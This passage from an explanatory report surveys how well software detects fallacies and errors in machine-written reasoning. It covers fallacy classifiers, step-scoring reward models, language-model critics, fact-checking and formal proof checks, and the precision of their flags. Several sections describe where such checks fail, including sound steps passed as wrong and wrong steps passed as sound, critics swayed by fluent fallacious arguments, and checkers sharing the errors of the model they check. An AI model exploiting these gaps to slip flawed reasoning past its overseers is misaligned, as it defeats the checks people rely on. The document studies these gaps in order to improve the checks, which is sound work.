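| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned which scheme an argument uses, and not whether the argument uses it correctly. The control arguments, which Gemini also wrote, support this. ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy name that belongs to the scheme they actually use, and only 0.4% with the name of the source fallacy. In the invented example, it would tend to call both the dentist and the survey chief "appeal to authority", and the 50 towns "hasty generalisation". The labels would not track the scheme so closely if the jump from 16.6% to 58.9% arose just because Gemini's prose looked odd to a classifier trained on human comments,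 or because carefully written arguments are harder to classify.

The control is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. Gemini's instructions included a check that a reader would recognise the target type for the control arguments, but not for the matched arguments. That probably made the control arguments unusually typical of their schemes, so 85.9% may be too high. The filtering also did not check that the control arguments were sound, and a panel of annotators who later judged 40 of them found 77.5% valid. Since ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the control arguments, some of those flags must have been correct.

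In a stricter check, three annotators who had not seen the classifier's output judged 72 of the matched arguments and confirmed 67 as valid. ModernBERT wrongly flagged 56.6% of the 53 confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa, so hidden fallacies in the matched set explain very little of the gap. Retraining from scratch on Reddit comments did not help either. The retrained model flagged 5.7% of valid Reddit comments and 62.0% of the matched arguments made from Reddit fallacies.

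The best evidence that Gemini did not create the problem comes from only 13 arguments. The researchers found them in existing benchmarks, and all are sound, were written by people before the study, and share a scheme with a fallacy. ModernBERT flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments and 5 of 85 passages that were not arguments. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the classifier called it an appeal to majority. With so few cases, the margin of error is wide, from about 29% to 77%, but even the low end is above the benchmark's own figure of 16.6%.

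The effect also varies by fallacy. It was weak for appeals to nature and false dilemmas. It was absent for hasty generalisation in a set of arguments from an online game, where ModernBERT flagged 6.8% of the matched arguments. The CoCoLoFa-trained classifier flagged 26.2% of Touché's sound comments, compared with 16.3% of ordinary valid Reddit comments and 42.9% of matched arguments from Reddit. Sound comments chosen because they resemble a fallacy seem to make a test harder, though not as hard as arguments written to answer the critical question do.

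Singh and colleagues warn that 58.9% is not the rate a deployed classifier would show, because it depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments as well as on the classifier. A different prompt would have changed it. They add that any system for flagging fallacies will be given correct arguments, and the benchmark's low rate does not show how it will handle them. An assistant that cites relevant experts and generalises from decent samples produces such arguments, and the flag on Dr Hale is an example of one mistaken for a fallacy.

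### A yes-or-no question gives a different answer

The language models' raw flagging rates depend heavily on what the prompt asks. Qwen flagged about a third of the valid comments and about a third of the matched arguments, but it gave the source fallacy's name to matched arguments far more often than to control arguments. This suggests that scheme has an effect that the flagging rates alone don't show.

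Singh and colleagues then asked the three models only whether the argument commits a logical fallacy, yes or no, and the gap reversed. The models flagged matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own valid comments, by 7.7 points for Sonnet 5, 33.2 for Haiku 4.5 and 25.6 for Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that a list of names forces the model to commit to a type, and most of the benchmark's valid comments fit none of the eight. A yes-or-no question lets a model object to any weakness. Casual comments have many weaknesses, whereas Gemini had instructions to write sound arguments, so the reversal is not surprising.

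Matched arguments therefore cause the most trouble when a flag has to name the fallacy. Yes-or-no flags can still be inaccurate, for example if a model flags most casual comments.

The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, over-flagged matched arguments far less than Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model that could reason first might do better. The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. Papadopulos and colleagues report an advantage for models that reason before answering, but the best result for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, was within a point of o4-mini's.

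### Attempts at repair

In a DeBERTa study, Singh tried to remove the bias by changing the training data. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs of arguments with similar wording, one valid and one fallacious. In one pair, a man has not eaten for 12 hours, and the valid argument concludes that he is probably hungry, while the fallacious one concludes that he must be a terrible guitar player. A classifier that reacts to the word "so" gets one of the two wrong, and training on such pairs should push it towards using the link between premise and conclusion.

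Singh tested the result on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them valid. About 60% of the valid ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore" that tend to make classifiers flag a fallacy. Singh gave the same arguments to two of Meta's Llama models, using differently worded prompts.

| Classifier | Fallacies caught | Valid arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, news comments only | 84.0% | 64.0% |
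| DeBERTa, with each pair included once | 100% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa, with each pair included three times | 95.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "valid or fallacy" prompt | 98.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "has a logical fallacy?" prompt | 98.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, "valid or fallacy" prompt | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, "has a logical fallacy?" prompt | 100% | 74.0% |

The extra pairs cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate from 64% to 26.7% and brought its F1 to 85.9%. On the CoCoLoFa test set, F1 rose only from 86.2% to 86.6%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the improvement. This fits Singh and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks lack the arguments that reveal over-flagging.

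It is less clear whether the repaired classifier detects flaws in reasoning. A fallacious conclusion about guitar playing is absurd, so a classifier might learn to spot absurd conclusions without learning to check whether a source is qualified or a sample is large enough. The remaining errors suggest this. The classifier still labeled reasonable worries about a researcher's funding *ad hominem*, and it missed some *post hoc* arguments, where the mistake has no surface signs. Singh also trained each version only once and chose and lightly paraphrased the test arguments, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

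The better prompt for the Llama models is an ordinary one that asks them to classify an argument as "VALID" or "FALLACY" and explains each word in a short phrase. The worse prompt asks whether the argument has a logical fallacy. Boudry's students found fallacies that weren't there when they had to look for some, and the worse prompt seems to have had a similar effect on the models. Singh takes this sensitivity to prompts as a reason to prefer a fine-tuned classifier, which needs no prompt. That is a good reason if users type their own questions, but a weaker one for a flagging tool, whose developer writes the prompt once and can test it beforehand. With the better prompt, both Llama models also flagged fewer valid arguments than the repaired DeBERTa did.

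Another approach is to make the model answer explicit questions before it names a fallacy. Blodgett and colleagues found that their prompts worked better when they described the tests for each label and required the model to state which part of the text met them. Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 42.2% to 55.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 44.0% to 36.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 43.5% to 39.2%. The researchers then added a map of fallacies that models tend to confuse and told the models to check the fallacies linked to any match. All three models then exceeded their original accuracy, with Claude reaching 62.9%, GPT-4o 47.8% and Gemini 52.2%.

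Those gains are probably overstated, because Wang and colleagues drew the map from the models' own mistakes and then tested the models on the same 232 statements. They also report that the models did not reliably work through the questions, even when instructed to. Some of the labels overlap, since an appeal to fear is also an appeal to emotion. All 232 statements were examples of fallacies, so the test can't measure whether explicit questions reduce false flags, which is the main reason for asking them.

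Walton's critical questions seem to be the natural remedy, because they distinguish a matched argument from its fallacious source. Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence ran a small version of the matched test in 2023, using one valid and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes, and found that models struggled to tell them apart. They have since proposed a system that answers the critical questions in two stages. According to Singh and colleagues, it needs extra labelled data and has to run two models each time it is used. Singh and colleagues have released their own arguments so that developers can test existing classifiers, but they have not yet shown that training on such arguments lowers false-positive rates.

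### Human judgement as the yardstick

Another weakness of human labels is that people judge an argument partly by who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed each of 505 Americans 32 comments from CoCoLoFa, half of them fallacious, and asked them to rate each comment's logical accuracy on a five-point scale. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that one had written them with the other's help. A control group read nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

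| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None stated | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings whatever the label. The human-led label shrank the gap between ratings of sound and unsound comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5, so readers were much worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Participants who saw that label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully.

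GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments as people, under the same author labels, and the labels hardly changed their ratings. This makes the models more consistent than people, but not necessarily better at detecting fallacies. The average gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. People who saw no author label did slightly better than all three models. People were lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition.

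Anyone who collects human labels to train or test a classifier should therefore hide the author's identity from the annotators. The result is mildly reassuring for machine reasoning, because readers usually know that an AI wrote it, and the AI label left people's judgements close to those of the control group. However, the study treats CoCoLoFa's labels as correct, although Nahar and colleagues note that experts disagree substantially about them. It also used short comments, a high proportion of them fallacious, and nobody knows whether a byline matters as much over several pages of reasoning.

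### Long machine-written reasoning

None of these tests uses a long chain of thought. CAMPFIRE has the longest texts, but they are published articles, not AI reasoning. The matched arguments of Singh and colleagues are machine-written, but they are only a few sentences long and imitate casual online comments. The steps in a chain of thought depend on one another, so a classifier that reads one step at a time can miss what makes the reasoning weak. CAMPFIRE gives some support for this, since the models did much better when they labelled all the clauses of a document together than one by one.

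The labels also fit machine reasoning poorly. Park and colleagues found that the most common error in chains written by models was a missing step, and CoCoLoFa and Touché have no label for one. Their eight types are appeals to authority, majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemma, hasty generalisation and slippery slope. None of these covers the *post hoc* inference, the wrong date, the wrong sum or the contradiction in the library argument. The list does cover the scheme in the sentence about Dr Hale, although that sentence is sound.

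Long, fluent reasoning may also persuade the model checking it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry*, had language models write 19,492 fallacious arguments for false answers to factual questions, then presented up to three of these arguments to models that had already answered correctly and resisted the bare false claim. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the false answer in about 90% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in about 45%. The arguments also contained invented facts, so the fallacies were not solely responsible, and the models were defending their own answers rather than checking someone else's reasoning.

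## How well can software find unsupported steps and false statements?

To catch the four errors in the library argument, a program would have to detect that the timing of the next town's loans doesn't show what caused the rise, look up the Public Libraries Act, redo the multiplication and compare the two counts of librarians. Developers build such programs mainly by training a model to score each step, prompting a general language model to act as a critic, splitting the text into claims and searching for evidence on each, or translating the text into logic for a solver or proof assistant to check.

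### Models that score each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step in a piece of reasoning, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely that step is to be right. The name comes from its original use, rewarding another model during training for good intermediate steps as well as for a correct final answer. A flagging tool can mark every step that scores below a chosen threshold.

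The scores can only be as good as the labels in the training data. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes two common sources of labels, both for mathematics. For PRM800K, people marked each step of a solution as good, neutral or bad. The annotators qualified by matching more than 75% of a set of reference labels, so as many as a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Math-Shepherd uses no human labels. Its developers cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and labeled the step with the share of endings that reached the right answer. If six of eight endings are right, the step gets 0.75.

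That share measures whether a step is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. A capable model that continues the library argument from the £1,200 staff cost might correct the slip and still reach the right total, so the false step would get a high label. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported a related bias. Its scorer gave marks that were too high on average when a much weaker model finished the reasoning, because the training labels reflected how often a stronger model would succeed.

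### Finding the first wrong step

The usual test for step checkers is ProcessBench. The checker receives a maths problem and a step-by-step solution, and must name the earliest wrong step or declare that every step is correct. Two accuracies go into the result. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b), so a checker that passes everything scores 0 on the first, 100 on the second and 0 overall. (The F1 for fallacy classifiers combines precision and recall, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.)

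| Checker | Year | School problems: errors located / sound solutions passed | Olympiad-level problems: errors located / sound solutions passed | F1, average of four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | 2024 | 88.9 / 97.9 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B, step scorer | 2026 | 62.3 / 93.4 | 72.5 / 78.3 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B, step scorer | 2025 | 61.4 / 92.7 | 68.8 / 79.7 | 74.3 |
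| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step scorer | 2025 | 72.0 / 96.4 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B, step scorer | 2024 | 32.4 / 91.7 | 14.2 / 73.0 | 31.5 |

The Qwen figures come from Pisano and Navigli. The rest come from *GPRM*, in which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published their own scorer in November 2026. Most scorers judge a step from the problem and the steps before it. GPRM also uses the steps that follow and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Later steps help because reasoning models often start down a wrong path and then turn back, and a scorer that hasn't read the recovery tends to mark the abandoned attempt as the first error. Adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the scorer picked the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

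Even so, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 with no special training for the task, beats GPRM by 12 points. GPRM outperforms o1-mini only on another benchmark, PRMBench, though Zhang and colleagues list o1-mini among the models it beats. Step scorers are small, which helps when scoring millions of steps while training a model but matters much less when checking one answer for one reader.

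Step scorers also do badly outside mathematics. Pisano and Navigli tested them on MR-Ben, which sets the same task for several subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, averaged 28.2 across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. Pisano and Navigli improved on this by adding a million steps from planning puzzles, whose rules let a program label each step, but their best scorer averaged only 35.7. The library argument is closer to these subjects than to olympiad algebra.

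### High marks for plausible wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) compares how checkers treat sound and wrong steps on PRMBench. In the paper, a "false positive" is a wrong step that the checker marks as correct, because "correct" is the positive verdict. For a flagging tool, this is a missed error.

| Checker | Sound steps passed | Wrong steps passed |
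|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct throughout, but 73.1% of the individual steps are correct, because a flawed solution usually contains many good steps. A model trained on these labels one at a time can do well by favouring "correct" and rewarding steps that read fluently. GenPRM has the opposite fault, catching about three-quarters of the wrong steps but also flagging nearly half of the sound ones.

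In a chain of 100 steps with PRM800K's proportions, 27 would be wrong. If the benchmark rates held, Qwen-PRM-7B would flag 8 of those, miss the other 19, and also flag 3 sound steps. About 21% of the unflagged steps would then be wrong, compared with 27% of all steps, so a reader would learn very little from the absence of a flag.

Agrawal and colleagues show that such misses put a ceiling on what a checker can do. Suppose a program draws many candidate solutions and picks one that the checker passes. Let p be the share of candidates that are sound and α the chance that an unsound one passes. Even if the checker never rejects a sound solution, the chance that the chosen one is sound can't rise above

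> p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × α]

With p at 0.5 and α at 0.4, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, however many candidates the program draws. In automatic search, where extra candidates are easy to generate, rejecting sound solutions only means that the program has to draw more of them. But both kinds of mistake cause problems for a person who reads flags.

One remedy is to train the scorer on pairs with the same opening, one followed by a right step and the other by a wrong one, so that it learns to rank the right step higher. Many of the wrong steps are later steps from the same solution, moved to an earlier point where they don't yet follow, so nobody has to write them. This training cut the share of wrong steps that the scorer passed from 69.3% to 47.1%.

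### A language model as critic

A general model can act as a critic without training for the task. The developer gives it the problem and the numbered steps, and asks for the first wrong one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reports the most recent ProcessBench result for a leading model, from a test of Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge for other experiments. The November 2026 test used 200 solutions from the two easier problem sets. Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones.

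That is an F1 of about 91, the same as o1-mini's average on those two sets two years earlier. The comparison even favours Opus 5.5, because the researchers' protocol gives the judge a worked reference solution and the correct answer, which a reader with a new question doesn't have. Checking has probably improved in those two years, and ambiguous cases may explain part of the plateau. Opus 5.5 came within one step of the labelled error in 94 of 100 cases, so some of its misses are probably disagreements about where an error begins. With 100 flawed solutions, chance could also move the figure by several points.

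Harder material leaves more room for error. For *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), experts marked the first error in 550 proofs written by GPT-4o, covering olympiad and university mathematics. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an olympiad proof was sound 88.3% of the time, but it both judged the proof correctly and located any error only 72.3% of the time. In 16% of the proofs, therefore, it correctly rejected the proof but pointed to the wrong step. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 71% on the stricter measure. A flag in the wrong place still warns the reader, but a reader who finds nothing wrong at the marked step may dismiss the warning.

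Mistakes are even harder to find in records of AI agents at work. *CatchBench* (August 2026) includes a test in which a model reads the record of a failed run and names the decisive mistake. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the human label in 45.2% of 126 runs. The researchers had cut steps off at 1,500 characters, which shortened about a quarter of them, so some of the mistakes may have been removed from the text the models read.

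One reason for misplaced flags is that an error often becomes visible only later. Suppose the assistant had gone on from its £1,200 figure to write that Sunday opening would cost less than the library's window cleaning. A checker might accept the sum and flag the comparison. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for such cases. A language model checks whether each block of reasoning follows from what comes before and whether it can support what comes next. If the two checks disagree, the model rereads that stretch in smaller pieces. It then lists at most five possible sources of the problem, rewrites each one, and checks whether the change removes the inconsistency.

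Results reported in September 2026 cover 400 school-level solutions from ProcessBench. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the procedure located 76.8% of errors, compared with 65.7% when the model judged the whole solution at once, but it passed fewer of the sound solutions (90.7%, down from 93.3%). With DeepSeek-V3.2, it located no more errors than whole-solution judging but passed 95.3% of the sound solutions, up from 79.3%. On 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half the difficulty seemed to lie in the subject itself, since no method with any of the four models located more than 45% of the planted errors. A medical statement can be plausible on its own even when an earlier choice has misdirected the diagnosis.

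### Splitting text into claims and searching

Scorers and critics rely on what a model has learned, but a fact-checking program searches outside sources. It splits the text into separate claims, drops those that nobody could check, turns each of the rest into a search query, and compares the results with the claim. For the fifth sentence of the library argument, a search would quickly turn up the 1850 Act. The method suits false statements but helps little with unsupported steps, because a web page can't show whether sentence (3) follows from sentence (2).

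The most useful figures on accuracy come from fact-checks of political claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna, which gave 15 language models more than 6,000 claims already rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Working from memory, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, which gives the six ratings equal weight. Random guessing would score at most 0.17. Letting the models reason first added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often found nothing useful.

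DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best set-up scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information. That seems partly right, but the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the 0.90 mostly shows that a model can match a claim to an existing verdict. Most claims in a chain of thought have no such verdict. The low scores also somewhat understate how well the models could flag errors, because a model that chose "Half True" for a "Mostly True" claim was counted as wrong, while a flag only has to separate true from false. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 may well do better.

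### Solvers and proof assistants

A program can check a step by giving a solver, such as the one in Amazon's checker, the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true together, the conclusion follows. Otherwise, the solver returns a scenario in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The solver would also catch the contradiction between two and three librarians, since no scenario contains both.

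It would also reject the claim that Sunday opening caused the rise in loans, because something else could have caused it. But it would reject the sentence about Dr Hale for the same reason, since Dr Hale's findings don't guarantee anything about this town's visitors.

For mathematics, researchers often use a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs. The check is exact, but it covers only the formal statement submitted. Suppose a written proof claims that if n² is even, then n is even. A model translating this into Lean might reverse it to say that if n is even, then n² is even. Lean would accept a proof of the reversed statement, and the step in the written proof would remain unchecked.

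Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve around this problem. It breaks a proof into small transitions, picks out the suspicious ones and writes each as a claim to check. A language model translates the claim into Lean, and a second check scores how well the translation preserves the original:

> faithfulness = √(premises kept × conclusion kept) × overall match

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A translation that keeps every premise but only a quarter of the conclusion, with a perfect overall match, scores √0.25, or 0.5. Only translations that score well enough go to Lean, which tries to prove the claim or its negation. If Lean runs out of time, FaithSieve records the result as inconclusive, because failing to find a proof is not evidence of an error.

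With this help, GPT-5.4 identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of the olympiad proofs, up from 72.3%. On the university proofs, the figure rose from 75.0% to 84.5%. When the researchers loosened the faithfulness check, the olympiad figure fell to 70.9%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 with no formal help. Lean was as strict as before, so the drop came from the translations. A language model also performs the faithfulness check, so the formal verdict on a written proof can still be wrong.

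*FaithformBench* (2026), also from August, tests that link directly. The researchers had eight models translate steps from ProcessBench into formal statements, then had a theorem prover try to prove each statement and its negation. If a wrong step stays wrong in translation, the prover should be able to prove the negation. Most of the models had fairly low failure rates on school problems. On the three harder sets, only Goedel, a small specialised model, kept its failure rate below 10%. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

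The written statement may also fail to express what its author meant. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) described a trial of three GPT models on 200 conjectures from recent mathematical preprints. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125. Some of the counterexamples may exploit a missing assumption or a wording error, so that they refute the printed conjecture but leave the intended one open. A proof assistant could still confirm every line of such a counterexample.

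### ReasonDiag, a tool that combines the methods

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, March 2026) combines several of these methods in ReasonDiag, a program for ordinary users. Its example is the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The chain of thought gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts that from 2025.

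ReasonDiag first splits the text into sentences. GPT-5 identifies which of them make a claim that can be true or false, and lists the earlier sentences that each one relies on. The result is a premise tree, in which the subtraction depends on the launch date. A fact-checking tool then searches the web for evidence on each claim, and flags the claim if the sources refute it, conflict on it or don't address it. To check the logic, GPT-5 translates each sentence and its premises into formulas, which become a small program for the solver Z3. Chen and colleagues designed this check to fail on any small leap or unstated assumption. The interface outlines in red every step that depends on a flagged one, so the reader can follow an error from its source to the answer.

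Chen and colleagues tested the flags on 13 chains of thought with 2,030 sentences, 1,171 of which made a checkable claim. Ten annotators marked the errors, including those that the model had later corrected. The test compared ReasonDiag with GPT-5 working alone under two prompts.

| Checker (March 2026) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, plain yes-or-no prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
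| GPT-5, prompt adapted from the DeltaBench benchmark | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag's F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.386, but its average precision of 0.306 and average recall of 0.801 would give 0.443. The figures differ because Chen and colleagues calculated all three measures for each of the 13 chains and then averaged them, so a chain with 28 checkable sentences counts as much as one with 154. ReasonDiag's precision on the five longest chains ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, and long chains tend to attract more flags, so the share of all its flags that were correct was probably below 0.306.

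The full system of tree, search and solver found more errors than the plain prompt but also raised more wrong flags. Chen and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because a reader must search the entire text for a missed error but only has to check one sentence for a wrong flag. This is reasonable when wrong flags are few and scattered. However, in one chain of 150 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag flagged two unbroken runs of 18 and 98 steps, and its precision was 0.08.

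The shorter run began with a true statement, that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The program searched the web, found a similar but different claim, and treated it as a refutation, so every step that relied on the statement inherited the flag. Inherited flags account for 44.5% of ReasonDiag's false alarms. Chen and colleagues point out that a reader can clear a whole run by checking its first step, though here the reader would need to know enough about triangular numbers to overrule the program.

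They also interviewed 16 people from a local university, after showing them how the tool worked and giving them two flawed chains to diagnose. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. One said that finding the root cause still took a fair amount of reasoning, and several wanted the tool to fix errors as well as mark them. Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps "compared to reading plain texts alone", but the study had no control group that read only the plain text. The ratings also measure how useful people found the tool, not how many errors they found with it.

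### Missing steps and repeated errors

Every method here has trouble with missing steps, as did the readers and models in Park and colleagues' experiment. A scorer has no sentence to score, and a search program has no claim to look up. In November 2026, GPRM's largest version scored 65.9 in PRMBench's category for missing prerequisites, compared with 75.4 to 82.6 in the four categories for unsound steps. A solver can do better, because a conclusion stops following when a premise is missing. But it can't tell a premise that the writer wrongly skipped from one that was too obvious to state, which is why a strict logic check like ReasonDiag's raises so many false alarms.

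A popular way to find doubtful claims is to ask a model the same question many times and see which claims recur. Errors that the model makes with confidence are harder to find this way, because they tend to recur too. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." "Polish physicist" gets an uncertainty of 0.08, and "1901", which is wrong because she won in 1903, gets 0.81. Their program learns to predict these uncertainties from the model's internal activity, without the repeated questions. For each of five open models, it rated a doubtful claim as more uncertain than a solid one more than 90% of the time.

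But the program learns to predict the share of repeated answers that fail to support the claim. If a model has learned the wrong date and gives 1901 every time, that share is zero, and the program learns to treat the error as certain. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, acknowledge the same limit for a score they proposed in July and have not yet tested. Park and colleagues' repeated checks for omissions showed that repeating the check has the same weakness as repeating the question.

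A checker from another company might not share the misconception. Shukla and colleagues would require one, and would not count a larger or retrained version of the same model as independent. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* used GPT models both to solve the conjectures and to review the solutions, and warns that the two may share mathematical errors. None of these studies shows how far models from different companies also share them. Shukla and colleagues also say that a calculation should override the models' opinions wherever one is possible, a rule that works even if the models share errors. A calculation would settle the £1,200 in the library argument, but not the cause of the rise in loans, where a program has nothing to calculate.

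## What share of the flags will be wrong?

Most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if it catches most errors and seldom flags a sound step. Sound steps usually far outnumber wrong ones, so flagging even a small share of the sound steps can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### The precision formula

Suppose a chain of thought has 100 steps, 2 of them wrong, and the checker has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. On average, it will flag 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the wrong steps and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 of the sound ones. Its precision is therefore 1.6 / 6.5, or about 25%, so about three in four flags will be wrong.

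For the general formula, write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Correctly flagged steps make up r × b of all the steps, and wrongly flagged ones make up f × (1 − b), so

> precision = rb ÷ [rb + f(1 − b)]

Bayes' theorem applies to a flag as it does to an expert's word. The checker is 16 times as likely to flag a wrong step as a sound one (0.8 against 0.05), so a flag is strong evidence of an error. But the odds that any given step was sound were 49 to 1 before the flag, and the flag only lowers them to about 3 to 1.

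Better recall would raise precision only slightly. A checker that caught both errors would have a precision of 29%, whereas halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 40%. Reaching 90% precision with a recall of 0.8 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.18%, or one sound step wrongly flagged in every 550.

Computer security researchers had met this problem by 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting computer break-ins needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as high recall. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining detectors of that time could not get their false-alarm rate below one in a thousand, and that it is still unclear how low the rate has to be.

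Scientific publishing now has the same problem with invented references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for them and calculated each program's precision if 2% of references were fake, a rate they consider realistic for conference submissions. The table's last column applies the formula to an even mix of real and fake references.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, 2% fake | Precision, half fake |
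|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 24.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 10.7% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4.0% | 67% |

The first row is almost the same as the worked example. It also gives a favorable picture of the program, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treat the program's scores as an upper bound. More than half of the references in their test are fake, so reporting only the precision measured there would make any program look far better than it would on real submissions.

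Checkers of reasoning also produce a larger share of wrong flags when errors are rarer. On 100 steps of which 27 are wrong, most flags from the step scorer Qwen-PRM-7B would be correct. If only 2 were wrong, the rates that Agrawal and colleagues measured imply an average of 0.6 correct flags and 4.5 wrong ones, a precision of 12%.

Some checkers have a much lower false-positive rate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97 of 100 sound maths solutions. If the solutions had about ten steps each, that is roughly one false flag per 330 steps, or 0.3%. That is not far from the 0.18% target, though Opus 5.5 had a reference solution to help it.

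### Better reasoning makes the flags look worse

If a better model writes the reasoning and makes only one mistake in 200 steps, the same checker will give an average of 0.8 correct flags and almost 10 false ones, so its precision falls to about 7%. Its recall may well fall too, since the errors that a better model still makes are probably harder to spot.

When errors are very rare, a large share of even an excellent checker's flags can be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation, where a language model labels posts that break a platform's rules. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the detections false. The paper adds that most of these false detections are borderline cases. Some false flags on reasoning may also be borderline, such as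 a flag on a leap that is slightly too quick but that most readers would accept.

A second checker can remove many of the false flags. The Chinese technology company Tencent uses a static analyser, which searches code for bugs without running it. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 of its alarms on the company's advertising software, and 328 of them (76%) were false. The share would have exceeded 90% if they had counted alarms with incomplete records. They attribute the high share to a deliberate choice to catch more bugs even if that meant more false alarms.

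They then tried several filters that use a language model to judge each alarm. The best one, which also uses information about the paths the program can take, removed 94–98% of the false alarms. With the model DeepSeek-R1, it removed 95% and kept 86% of the real bugs. A filter with those rates would leave the worked example with about 1.4 correct flags and 0.25 false ones, a precision of 85%.

A filter for everyday reasoning probably would not do as well. With a plain prompt, the same language models removed only 26–52% of Tencent's false alarms, so most of the gain came from exact facts about the code. No comparable facts exist for checking the claim that Sunday opening raised the next town's loans.

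### False flags on a fully correct chain

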